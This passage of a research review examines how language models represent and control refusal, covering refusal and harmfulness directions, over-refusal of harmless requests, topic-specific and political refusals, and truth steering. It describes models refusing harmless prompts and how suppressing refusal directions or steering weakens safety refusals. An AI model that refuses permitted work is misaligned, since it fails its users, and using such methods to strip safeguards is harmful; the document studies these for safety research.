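Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both sufficient and necessary for refusal. They were more cautious about what it meant, calling the result an existence proof and noting that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful instructions were also the ones that the models declined.

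### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. A model sometimes answers a harmful request or declines a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill the lights". In these cases, whether the model refuses doesn't match whether the request is harmful.

They looked at activations in two places: at the last token of the user's request, and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the reply starts. At each place they scored a mistaken case by

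s = cos(activation, average for declined harmful requests) − cos(activation, average for answered harmless requests)

A positive score means that the activation looks more like that of a declined harmful request. At the end of the request, most harmful requests that the model answered scored positive and most harmless requests that it declined scored negative, so the activations there reflected whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and the activations reflected whether the model was about to decline. This held in all three models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion weights, although in Llama-2 the reversal appeared only in later layers.

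Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first place and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model decline 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. But both directions push towards refusal in ordinary conversation, so the researchers needed a task in which the two would push in opposite ways.

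The reply-inversion test is designed to distinguish recognising harm from a tendency to refuse. It adds a question after the user's request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and instructs the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that represents the request as harmful should give the agreeable-sounding answer, "Certainly", while a plain tendency to refuse should favour "No".

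| Direction added to a harmless request | Ordinary reply | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Helpful answer | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refusal, more often in some models than others | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refusal | Generally stays "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's verdict on the request, while the refusal direction mostly didn't, which is good evidence that the two are distinct. It is weaker evidence of what the refusal direction represents. Subtracting that direction tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests, so the direction may encode a shallow leaning towards negative replies rather than a decision to decline.

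Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. This suggests that several judgments about harm lead to much the same refusal. The model can also judge a request correctly as harmless and still refuse it. Among harmless requests that Qwen2 had declined, a detector built on the model's own harmfulness signal classified 91.6% correctly, compared with 50% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to spot unsafe requests. Among harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, the detector identified 54.6% and Llama Guard 3 identified 59.4%. Qwen2 apparently did not represent many of these requests as harmful.

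*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a similar split between detecting harm and refusing in Sarvam-30B, a larger and quite different model. Sarvam-30B works in English and the major Indian languages, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. It refuses harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training text, though it still seems to detect the harm. In a middle layer, the harm directions for English and for five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

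The harm direction still influenced what the model did. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step while the model wrote, Sarvam-30B declined 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding it for a single step raised the probability of refusal in nearby layers, but the effect had vanished by the final layer. Steering with the direction that distinguished refusals from other replies worked in at most one of five attempts. Five attempts is very few, but the result suggests that a direction can distinguish refusals without reliably causing them, as was the case with truth directions. Written reasoning may matter because it lets the model build up to a refusal over many tokens.

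### Eleven reasons to decline

Harm isn't the only reason to turn a request down. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Four are requests that the model can't properly fulfil:

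- incomplete requests, which lack something the model needs
- indeterminate requests, which have no definite answer
- unsupported requests, for things such as transcribing audio
- humanising requests, which treat the model as a person with a body and a past

The eleventh is over-refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a direction from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. Directions for the same kind computed from different prompts had average cosine similarities above 0.95. Directions for different kinds were less alike. The paper calls similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, but in its full table for Gemma, 18 of the 55 pairs are in that range, 26 are above it and 11 are below. Five of the safety kinds have similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another. The direction for incomplete requests has a similarity of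 only 0.13 with one general safety direction and −0.06 with the over-refusal direction.

Some of the overlap comes from the method, because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. Anything unusual about that pool would appear in all 10.

Although the directions differ, steering along any of them had broadly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. In Gemma, steering along the direction for help with crimes made the model refuse 95% of harmful requests and 22% of harmless ones at the lowest strength shown. At three times that strength, it refused 98% and 66%, and at six times, it refused every request. Because the model already refused nearly all harmful requests at the lowest strength, stronger steering mostly increased refusals of harmless ones.

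A little geometry shows how different directions could act as the same control. Suppose refusal depends only on how far an activation moves along one common direction. Steering with strength α along another direction, whose cosine similarity with the common one is c, then has the same effect as steering with strength cα along the common direction. If the crime direction stands in for the common one, its results predict how much over-refusal the four non-safety directions should cause. At a strength of 60 in Gemma, this gives:

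| Steering direction | Similarity to crime direction | Equivalent strength | Predicted over-refusal | Observed over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 24 | 53% | 47% |
| Humanising | 0.41 | 25 | 54% | 66% |
| Unsupported | 0.48 | 29 | 63% | 69% |
| Indeterminate | 0.57 | 34 | 71% | 71% |

The predictions interpolate between the rates that the crime direction produced at strengths of 10, 30 and 60. They are reasonably close, which suggests that a shared component accounts for much of the effect. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the same calculation mostly underestimates over-refusal at strengths of 30 and 100, by up to 18 percentage points. Qwen also had one exception, since steering along the direction for incomplete requests did not raise refusal at all.

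The choice of direction did affect how a model declined. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the humanising direction made it reply that it was an AI and not capable of theft. The direction for incomplete requests made it say that it couldn't understand the question, and the one for unqualified advice made it add that it was not a lawyer. A language model then sorted a larger set of refusals by the reason given. Gemma cited its own limitations in all the refusals from the humanising direction, and safety or ethics in all those from the unqualified-advice direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where even the humanising direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

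To see what the directions had in common, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Gemma's activations. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 latents that were active more often on declined harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At the layer they used for steering, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 latents, compared with about 61 expected by chance. The overlap may be inflated, since lists this long can include many latents that hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts. Steering with just the ten highest-ranked latents for each kind gives better evidence for a shared core. It again raised refusal and over-refusal together, while steering with random latents had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

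One of the shared latents is labelled "Disinformation & defamation", but the label is weak evidence that the latent has anything to do with misinformation in particular. GPT-4 labelled each latent after reading the prompts that activated it most strongly, and the labels depend heavily on which prompts it read. For example, it labelled another shared latent "Commissioned public-harm communications" on a mixture of all the prompts, but "Unsupported modality request" on requests for things the model can't do.

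The control found in these experiments affects refusal in general, not just refusal to produce misinformation. Turning it up would make a model refuse to write a false article about vaccines, but it would also make the model refuse ordinary questions about vaccines or yoga.

### What "one direction" can mean

Some of the disagreement about refusal comes from confusing three claims about a direction in a model's activations: that it is sufficient (adding it induces refusal), that it is necessary (the model can't refuse without it), and that it is the only direction that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues argued for the first two, but the title of their paper, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", is easy to read as the third.

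The third claim is almost certainly false. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, describe work from 2025 by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues, who identified several independent refusal directions and what they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding a few basic directions in positive amounts:

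c = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, with a₁ and a₂ not negative

If v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0, 1), the cone includes (3, 1), (1, 1) and every other direction between v₁ and v₂. If the cone hypothesis is right, any of these directions would control refusal. Since v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, two directions can have a cosine similarity of zero and still control the same behaviour, so researchers can't count mechanisms by counting dissimilar directions. A cone is also consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction suffices, because each direction in the cone would suffice on its own.

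Wang and colleagues asked how many directions are needed to control a behaviour reliably. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can both induce and suppress the behaviour, with little gained by adding more. In a hypothetical example where one direction works in 60% of cases, two in 90% and three in 91%, the dimensionality is two. They counted a case as a success only if the reply was still coherent.

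They compared two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B: ordinary safety refusal and what they call refusal in general contexts. They produced the latter by telling the model to decline everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. They tried one, two, three and five directions, computed in three ways.

One direction was enough to control safety refusal. All three ways of computing a direction gave reliable control in Qwen, and two of the three did in Llama, which is more evidence that no single direction is special. Even five directions were not enough to control instructed refusal, because using them did not reliably suppress it in Llama and made many replies incoherent in Qwen.

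Wang and colleagues measured safety refusal and instructed refusal differently, so the comparison is imperfect. For safety refusal, they computed directions from contrasting requests, before the model had replied. For instructed refusal, they used the activation at the end of a finished reply, which may carry little information about how the model came to decline. The instruction to refuse also stays in the prompt, so suppressing the refusal means making the model disobey it. Some of the extra complexity may therefore come from following instructions rather than from refusing.

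Across these studies, suppressing a safety-derived direction largely stops models from refusing harmful requests, but some other refusals, including mistaken ones, remain. So a single direction is close to necessary for safety refusal in many of the models tested, but not for refusal as a whole. All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most from models with fewer than 10 billion, so the conclusion may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

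A general truth direction was easier to detect than to use for steering. Refusal directions, by contrast, can be far apart and still push the model towards the same behaviour, so the control of refusal is more uniform than its representation.

### Why over-refusal differs between tasks

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that mistaken refusals have a different source from appropriate ones, which would make a single control over refusal less useful. They gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks that involved alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a similar sentence, and the model often declined.

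In the middle layers, activations were grouped mainly by task. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tighter and further apart, was 0.45 for tasks but only 0.17 for declined and answered requests within a task. Over-refusals were scattered among the answered requests for the same task rather than grouped with refusals of harmful requests. The average over-refusal direction overlapped only partly with the harmful-refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one of the layers where harmful refusals stood out most clearly.

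Maskey and colleagues distinguish two senses in which refusal might be linear. It is causally linear if changing activations along one direction changes the behaviour, and representationally linear if one direction accounts for most of the variation among examples. On their evidence, refusal of harmful requests is linear in both senses. A single direction accounted for 79.7% of the variation among harmful-refusal directions from different tasks. Over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests, was linear in neither sense, and summarising its activations took substantially more directions.

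The evidence on over-refusal is limited in places. All 48 over-refusals in the main set came from two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation. The harmful requests also differed in source and wording, and a probe separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the first layer. Wording may therefore explain part of the geometric difference. A larger set of 3,725 prompts across 12 tasks supports the broader point that the same text can be declined in one task and accepted in another.

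Fact-checkers often make such requests. For example, they may need a model to translate a false post about vaccines before they can rebut it. The task is legitimate, but the translation looks like text the model has learned not to produce. Increasing refusal to stop the model from writing false posts would probably make it refuse more fact-checking requests too. How often it refused could depend on whether the fact-checker asked for a translation, a summary or a reply.

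## How are refusals on particular topics learned, and how far do they spread?

Developers sometimes want a model to decline requests about one subject and answer everything else. For example, a company might not want its shopping assistant to discuss elections. It's fairly easy to train a model to do this, but the model then tends to refuse harmless questions too, including some on unrelated subjects. Even when it refuses only requests on the intended subject, its refusals do little to separate true claims from false ones, because they depend on what a request is about or what the user wants to do with the answer.

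### Training a topic refusal

Developers rarely publish a list of what they have trained a model to refuse. An exception is the open model Tulu-3-8B, whose safety-training data is public. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) lists its 36 refusal topics in ten categories. The misinformation category has three topics: misinformation itself, spreading false or misleading information, and causing material harm by spreading it. Questions with false presuppositions, such as "Why do mRNA vaccines change human DNA?", are in a different category, with incomplete and incomprehensible requests. The largest category, with 11 topics, is humanising requests, such as asking the model to describe a dream.

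López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, show how developers can train a refusal for part of a topic. They wanted Qwen3-8B to decline requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They generated about 40,000 requests for manipulative political content, varying the subtopic, the kind of user, the style and the length.
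2. They gave each request to the model along with an instruction to refuse, and a second model checked that the reply was a refusal.
3. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model to give the same refusal in response to the request alone.

On the first attempt, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the requests. Dropping those requests might have removed the hardest examples from the training data, so the researchers retried them with stronger instructions until only 0.20% were left. Training on the completed set raised the refusal rate for new requests of this kind from 9.47% to 84.75%.

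### Subtypes, siblings and parents

A model trained to decline questions about rivers should also decline questions about the Nile, but it should still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT to test this. They took 394 concepts from a knowledge graph, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. The concepts are harmless, so a model's existing safety training shouldn't affect the results much.

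For each concept, they made a model refuse questions about it and measured three things: how often it declined questions about the concept, how often it declined questions about subtypes, and how often it still answered questions about siblings and parents. They compared five methods:

- an instruction in the prompt
- an instruction with six worked examples that include reasoning
- steering towards refusal only when the activations indicate that a question is about the concept
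- fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers
- the same fine-tuning followed by preference training

Averaging their figures over the four open models that they tested with every method gives:

| Method | Declines the concept | Declines subtypes | Answers siblings and parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Instruction with examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Conditional steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
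| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | 63% | 46% | 85% |

No method does well in all three columns. Fine-tuning generalises best to subtypes, but the fine-tuned models also refuse almost a third of questions about sibling and parent concepts. Conditional steering avoids these extra refusals but misses many subtypes. In Llama 3.1, the methods that leave the weights unchanged also became less effective as the subtypes got further from the original concept.

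Fine-tuning's advantage on subtypes is probably smaller than it looks. The training data included 20 questions about subtypes as well as 20 about the concept itself, so fine-tuning partly taught the models the behaviour being tested. Not knowing how the concepts are related explains at most 35% of the models' failures on subtypes, so they often know, for example, that the Nile is a river and still answer a question about it.

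The averages also hide large differences between models. Given an instruction with examples, the smallest Gemma model declined 99% of questions about the concept but answered only 23% of those about siblings and parents. Given the same kind of prompt, GPT-4o declined 99.7% of questions about the concept and 79.6% of those about subtypes, and answered 94.6% of those about neighbours. GPT-4o also wrote the test questions, which may have helped it, but its result still suggests that some of the trade-off occurs because the smaller models are weaker.

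Combined concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks, were harder to isolate. On these, the fine-tuned models answered only 47.7% of questions about neighbouring concepts, and conditional steering had the best balance. Vasisht and colleagues therefore recommend methods like steering for narrow targets, such as misinformation about a topic.

They didn't test misinformation, though, and it doesn't fit easily into a benchmark organised by subject. "mRNA vaccines" is a subtype of "vaccines", but it covers both true and false claims about them. A model that scored perfectly for refusing "vaccines" would refuse to explain that mRNA vaccines don't alter DNA. To decline only the false claims, conditional steering would need to recognise falsehood from the activations, and truth directions are unreliable for the claims that fact-checkers handle.

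### Refusal outside the topic

SELECT measures how far refusals spread to neighbouring concepts, but training a model to refuse one topic can also make it refuse requests well beyond those concepts. López-Ávila and colleagues tested their model on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The original model declined 2% of them, but after training only on refusals of political manipulation, it declined 74%.

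The same training also cut the model's rate of unsafe responses to harmful, non-political requests from 26.26% to 0.14% across three general benchmarks. We would expect both results if the same mechanism controls political and safety refusals, as earlier steering experiments suggest.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, found a similar trade-off without changing the weights. They computed a refusal direction for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, largely from politically sensitive questions about China. They then steered towards it while the model answered 100 ordinary prompts and other questions about politics around the world, including whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing.

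| Steering towards refusal | Political questions | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% refused | Baseline |
| Weak | Nearly 50% refused | Minimal increase in refusals |
| Stronger | Up to 72% refused | Modest increase |
| Aiming for 100% political refusal | Near-total refusal | Most refused |

A direction derived from questions about China evidently also affects refusal on political questions about other places. Up to a point, it affects refusal on politics more than on other subjects, but past that point the model becomes largely unusable. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a practical system would need better-chosen data or a condition that turns steering on only for the intended subject, as in the SELECT experiments.

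### Training on both sides of the boundary

Developers can reduce this spread by including harmless examples in training. López-Ávila and colleagues tried pairs of requests on the same narrow subject that differ in what the user wants. One request might ask for a misleading post about postal voting, and the other for an explanation of how postal voting works. The model should decline the first and answer the second.

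In a separate run from the one that led to 74% over-refusal, they compared training with and without about 5,000 of the harmless halves of such pairs. They tested both versions on 1,539 new pairs:

| Requests declined | Without boundary examples | With boundary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless side | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful side | 91.88% | 87.72% |

The boundary examples prevented about 443 mistaken refusals and 64 correct ones. That looks like a good tradeoff for questions about politics, but elsewhere, that depends on how harmful the missed requests are and how common each kind of request is.

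The source of the harmless answers seems to matter too. In another comparison, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when the model's own answers, checked by a second model, replaced answers from an outside dataset. Both the source and the checking changed, so it isn't clear which helped.

These experiments cover only political persuasion, and most of them use one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also stress that where to set the boundary is a value judgement for whoever deploys the model. One organisation may want its assistant to help with a campaign speech when another would want it to refuse, and more training data can't settle that disagreement.

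### Stock phrases as a cause of spread

Part of the problem lies in how training refusals are worded. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason specific to the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

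| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

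The last column comes from MaliciousInstruct, one of two sets of harmful requests used in the study. Removing the stock phrase made the model far more willing to answer harmless questions, but slightly less safe. The third row is the most surprising, because a polite opening with no hint of refusal did nearly as much damage as an apology. The repeated opening itself therefore seems to be a large part of the problem. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever it sees an alarming word, without working out what the user wants.

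To test this, Kim and Kim chose five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, they trained a version of the model on data where only the replies to harmful requests containing that word began with a stock refusal. They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The version with stock refusals for "shoot" answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88% for the version trained on reasons alone. Its answers to questions with most of the other words changed little.

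All five versions showed a drop on their own word, but some drops were small, with a difference of just three questions for "kill". "Money" was an exception to the pattern because all five versions answered fewer money questions than the version trained on reasons alone, whichever word they had stock refusals for. The version with stock refusals for "money" answered 36%, the other four answered 42%, and the version trained on reasons alone answered 60%. Most of that drop therefore can't have come from linking refusals to the word "money".

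If the same thing happens with misinformation, training a model to decline requests for false articles about vaccines with one stock sentence could make it decline questions containing the word "vaccine". Replies that explain what is wrong with the particular request should carry less of that risk, though Kim and Kim didn't test factual claims.

### How earlier training affects spread

Refusal may also spread because two abilities share the same parts of the model before refusal training starts. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues studied this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), using two-layer models whose internals they could examine. The models learned two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. Each prompt contained four solved examples, from which the model had to infer which task applied to a fifth string.

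One group of models saw both tasks equally often throughout pre-training. The other group started with 90% of one task and 10% of the other, then gradually shifted to an even mix. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to decline one task and keep doing the other.

Models that had learned one task before the other mostly refused only the task they were meant to refuse. Models that had learned both together also refused many examples of the task they were supposed to keep doing, especially early in fine-tuning. This happened even though 10% of the fine-tuning examples showed them doing that task normally.

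To see why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled attention in the second layer by replacing its output with the average output. In models that had learned the tasks together, accuracy fell to about 52% on copying the first symbol and about 43% on copying the last. In models that had learned them in turn, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last, so these models used at least partly separate mechanisms for the two tasks. Refusal training used the mechanisms a model already had, so when the tasks shared them, refusal affected both.

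The comparison covers only models that learned both tasks well, which included all 100 of those that learned the tasks in turn but only 22 of the 100 that learned them together. Pre-training for large language models is closer to learning both together, because true and false claims about vaccines appear throughout the data, often in the same articles. That might make it hard to train a refusal that affects only the false claims. However, nobody has shown that the result holds in large models, and Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how large the effect would be there.

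### Political refusals in Chinese-developed models

The best-known topic refusals in widely used models concern Chinese politics. Rager and colleagues compared Llama-3.3-70B with DeepSeek-R1-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned from the same model for reasoning. DeepSeek's version declined requests about Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights, censorship and the Chinese political system, while Llama answered them. The models they studied behaved much more alike on requests about illegal activities.

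DeepSeek's version started from Llama, so its political refusals probably come from its extra training. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell whether its developers trained it to refuse each topic or the model generalised from a few. In 96% of the refusals they examined, the model ended its written reasoning as soon as it began. But when they made it skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it declined only three, so skipping the reasoning rarely causes a refusal by itself.

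These refusals can also survive attempts to remove them. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's model to answer political questions. The retrained model answered them at full precision, but a compressed version, with each weight rounded to 8 bits, again refused ten groups of topics, most of them sensitive in China. The retraining had apparently suppressed the refusals without removing everything that produces them. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to customers and fixed the problem by April 2025.

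Chinese regulations require providers of AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community to see whether their refusals followed the same distinction.

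One experiment changed only the setting of a political request, placing it in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models declined the request substantially more often when it was about China. In SELECT's terms, these models distinguish between sibling concepts, which shows that refusal on a topic can be quite narrow.

Another experiment varied whether the request would help people act together and whether it supported or opposed the government. Whether it would help people act together had more effect on refusals. The models were more likely to decline requests to mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. But they also declined some requests for criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked. In Chinese, they changed the subject more often than they refused outright.

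These experiments compare versions of a request within the same model, so they give good evidence about which features of a request affect refusal. They can't show that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and design. How much the two groups differed overall in political refusal depended on which models the researchers included.

### Topic refusals and the truth of a claim

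None of these boundaries depends on whether a claim is true. A Chinese-developed model that declines to discuss a protest withholds accurate history as well as rumours. The Qwen model trained to decline political manipulation might refuse to write an accurate leaflet aimed at young voters, but answer an innocent question with an outdated figure. Of the Tulu-3 topics, false presuppositions come closest to depending on truth. For example, a model can detect the false premise in "Why do mRNA vaccines change DNA?" only if it has learned that they don't.

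Some measures of refusal can count misleading content as a success. García-Ferrero and colleagues used a language model to judge answers, and a reply counted as a refusal if it changed the subject, left out important information or repeated a government's position. One such reply said that public discourse in China remained vibrant. With this measure, a rise in political refusals from 25% to 72% could include a rise in one-sided answers. The researchers didn't measure factual accuracy, so their results don't show whether users would see more misinformation or less.

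To see how refusing by subject affects the amount of false content, suppose a model receives 1,000 requests about vaccines, of which 50 ask for false articles and 950 are ordinary questions. Assume it writes a false article for each of the 50 it accepts, and gives an accurate answer to each of the 950 it accepts. The last two rows of the table use the refusal rates that López-Ávila and colleagues measured near the boundary of political manipulation, first without boundary examples and then with them.

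| Policy | False articles | Accurate answers | False share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline nothing | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Decline 90% of all vaccine requests | 5 | 95 | 5.0% |
| Decline by purpose, no boundary examples | 4 | 637 | 0.6% |
| Decline by purpose, with boundary examples | 6 | 910 | 0.7% |

Declining by subject removes 45 false articles, but also 855 accurate answers, so what remains is no more reliable than before. Declining by purpose works much better here. The actual number of mistaken refusals should be lower than in the third row, since most ordinary questions aren't near the boundary.

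Purpose works well in this example only because, by assumption, it correlates perfectly with falsehood. Honest errors, which the model represents as fact, would still get through.

A direct test of whether refusal depends on a claim's truth would keep the subject and task the same and change only the claim. For example, researchers could ask a model to write one post saying that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA and another saying that they don't, then compare how often it declines each. López-Ávila and colleagues' pairs differ in what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues' requests differ in country, political side and potential for organising. A model could handle all those differences correctly without representing any of the claims as true or false.

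## Does changing a model's truthfulness change what it refuses?

In some small open models, steering that made answers more accurate also made the models decline fewer harmful requests. Truth and refusal may still be separate mechanisms, because models seem to acquire them at different stages of training, and steering for unrelated traits can also shift refusal. Some refusals prevent inaccurate answers rather than harm, such as declining to guess a stranger's birthday.

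### When models learn truth and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions. If a direction already exists after pre-training, the base model's version of it should also work in the post-trained model.

The truth direction passed this test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions from the base and chat versions had a high cosine similarity. A probe built on the base model classified statements in the chat model about as well as the chat model's own probe, differing by at most 3.8 percentage points on any of six datasets. The two directions were also about equally effective at flipping the chat model's TRUE or FALSE verdicts. All the statements tested were plain factual ones, so the result is compatible with the shift in sycophantic lying that Ying and colleagues found after post-training.

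In Llama, the base and chat models' refusal directions had very little in common. Du and colleagues then added each direction to post-trained models responding to 100 harmless requests. The models normally refused at most 3% of these requests.

| Post-trained model | Declined with its own direction | Declined with the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's chat version | 100% | 8% |
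| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on Tulu-3 data | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 68% | 27% |

The base direction mostly transferred poorly, but the second row is a clear exception. Du and colleagues suggest that the preference training in Meta's version made that model less likely to refuse. But the two Llama models also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

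They conclude that models mostly develop an internal representation of truth in pre-training, while post-training substantially changes refusal. The evidence about truth is good, at least for simple statements. The claim about refusal is less certain because the Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mainly represent harmfulness, which models encode separately from refusal. In Llama, the directions also came from different token positions, which could make them look less alike, but this can't be the whole explanation because Gemma's directions came from the same position and transferred just as badly. Post-training probably builds on an existing capacity to refuse, as Kissane and colleagues suggested.

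### More accurate answers and fewer refusals

The mechanisms behind truthfulness and refusal can interfere with each other even if they develop at different times. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied two existing methods for making a model more truthful, including Inference-Time Intervention, to Llama-3-8B. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA scores but also led it to answer more harmful requests.

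The researchers then found a single direction for hallucination (stating false or unsupported things) by training the model on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. Steering the model mildly away from this direction raised accuracy on held-out questions from 14.4% to 15.6%, while the share of unsafe answers on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. The strongest steering raised accuracy to 26.1%, but the share of unsafe answers reached 74.8%.

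Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals, so an edit that reduces these heads' influence weakens both. Their remedy is to identify the features involved in refusal and keep further training from changing them. After fine-tuning on commonsense questions, the protected model gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 2.9% and 9.2% after two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning. However, this experiment didn't include the truthfulness edits, so it doesn't show that the remedy would remove the trade-off between truthfulness and refusal.

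An example in the paper also shows that a model can answer more questions without being more truthful. The original model declines a hostile question about race and crime, while the "truthful" version answers with crime rates for different racial and ethnic groups, which it attributes to the FBI. Every rate ends in 44.6 or 44.9, which is very unlikely in real statistics, so the model probably invented them. If it did, the original model's refusal had prevented some misinformation.

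The loss of refusals may not be specific to truth. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering often changed how many harmful requests the models answered. The meaning of a trait was a poor predictor of whether that number would rise or fall, and the overlap between the steering direction and the refusal direction was a better one. In the condition with the clearest effect, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five models, but almost none in the smallest.

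The geometry is the same as for the different refusal directions. Steering along a direction that partly opposes refusal also makes the model less likely to refuse, even if the developer only meant to change its openness. Developers can subtract the overlapping part from the steering direction, much as Ying and colleagues removed truth directions from activations. In the experiments, this correction consistently reduced the effect on safety. It might also help with truth steering, but refusal has more than one direction, so removing one may leave some interference. The correction could also remove part of what makes the steering work.

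### Side effects of reducing hallucination

Refusal isn't the only behaviour that shifts. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They steered for one behaviour at a time and measured what happened to the others, using 17 datasets in all. Their measure of side effects is

side effects = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

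taken over the datasets that the steering wasn't meant to affect. If three such scores change by 3, −4 and 0 points, the result is √(25/3) ≈ 2.9 points. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from cancelling out.

The hallucination tests covered answers that contradict a text supplied by the user and unsupported answers to questions based on Wikipedia. Siu and colleagues measured political views by asking models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning opinions. Steering against contradictions of the supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's choices to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. The shifts were particularly erratic when the researchers dropped a check that rejects steering directions if they greatly alter the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

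The two models moved in opposite directions, so these shifts suggest that the steering directions contained something political that differed between models. They aren't evidence that more accurate models lean left or right. A developer trying to reduce errors about vaccines could also change how a model answers questions about taxation, without knowing in advance which way the answers would shift.

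Steering only on relevant prompts usually gave a better balance of benefits and side effects. Even then, in one setting, steering Llama against hallucination partly weakened its refusal of harmful requests and made it more biased. Reasoning changed much less than other behaviour, with average side effects below 2%, so a developer who tested only reasoning could miss these changes.

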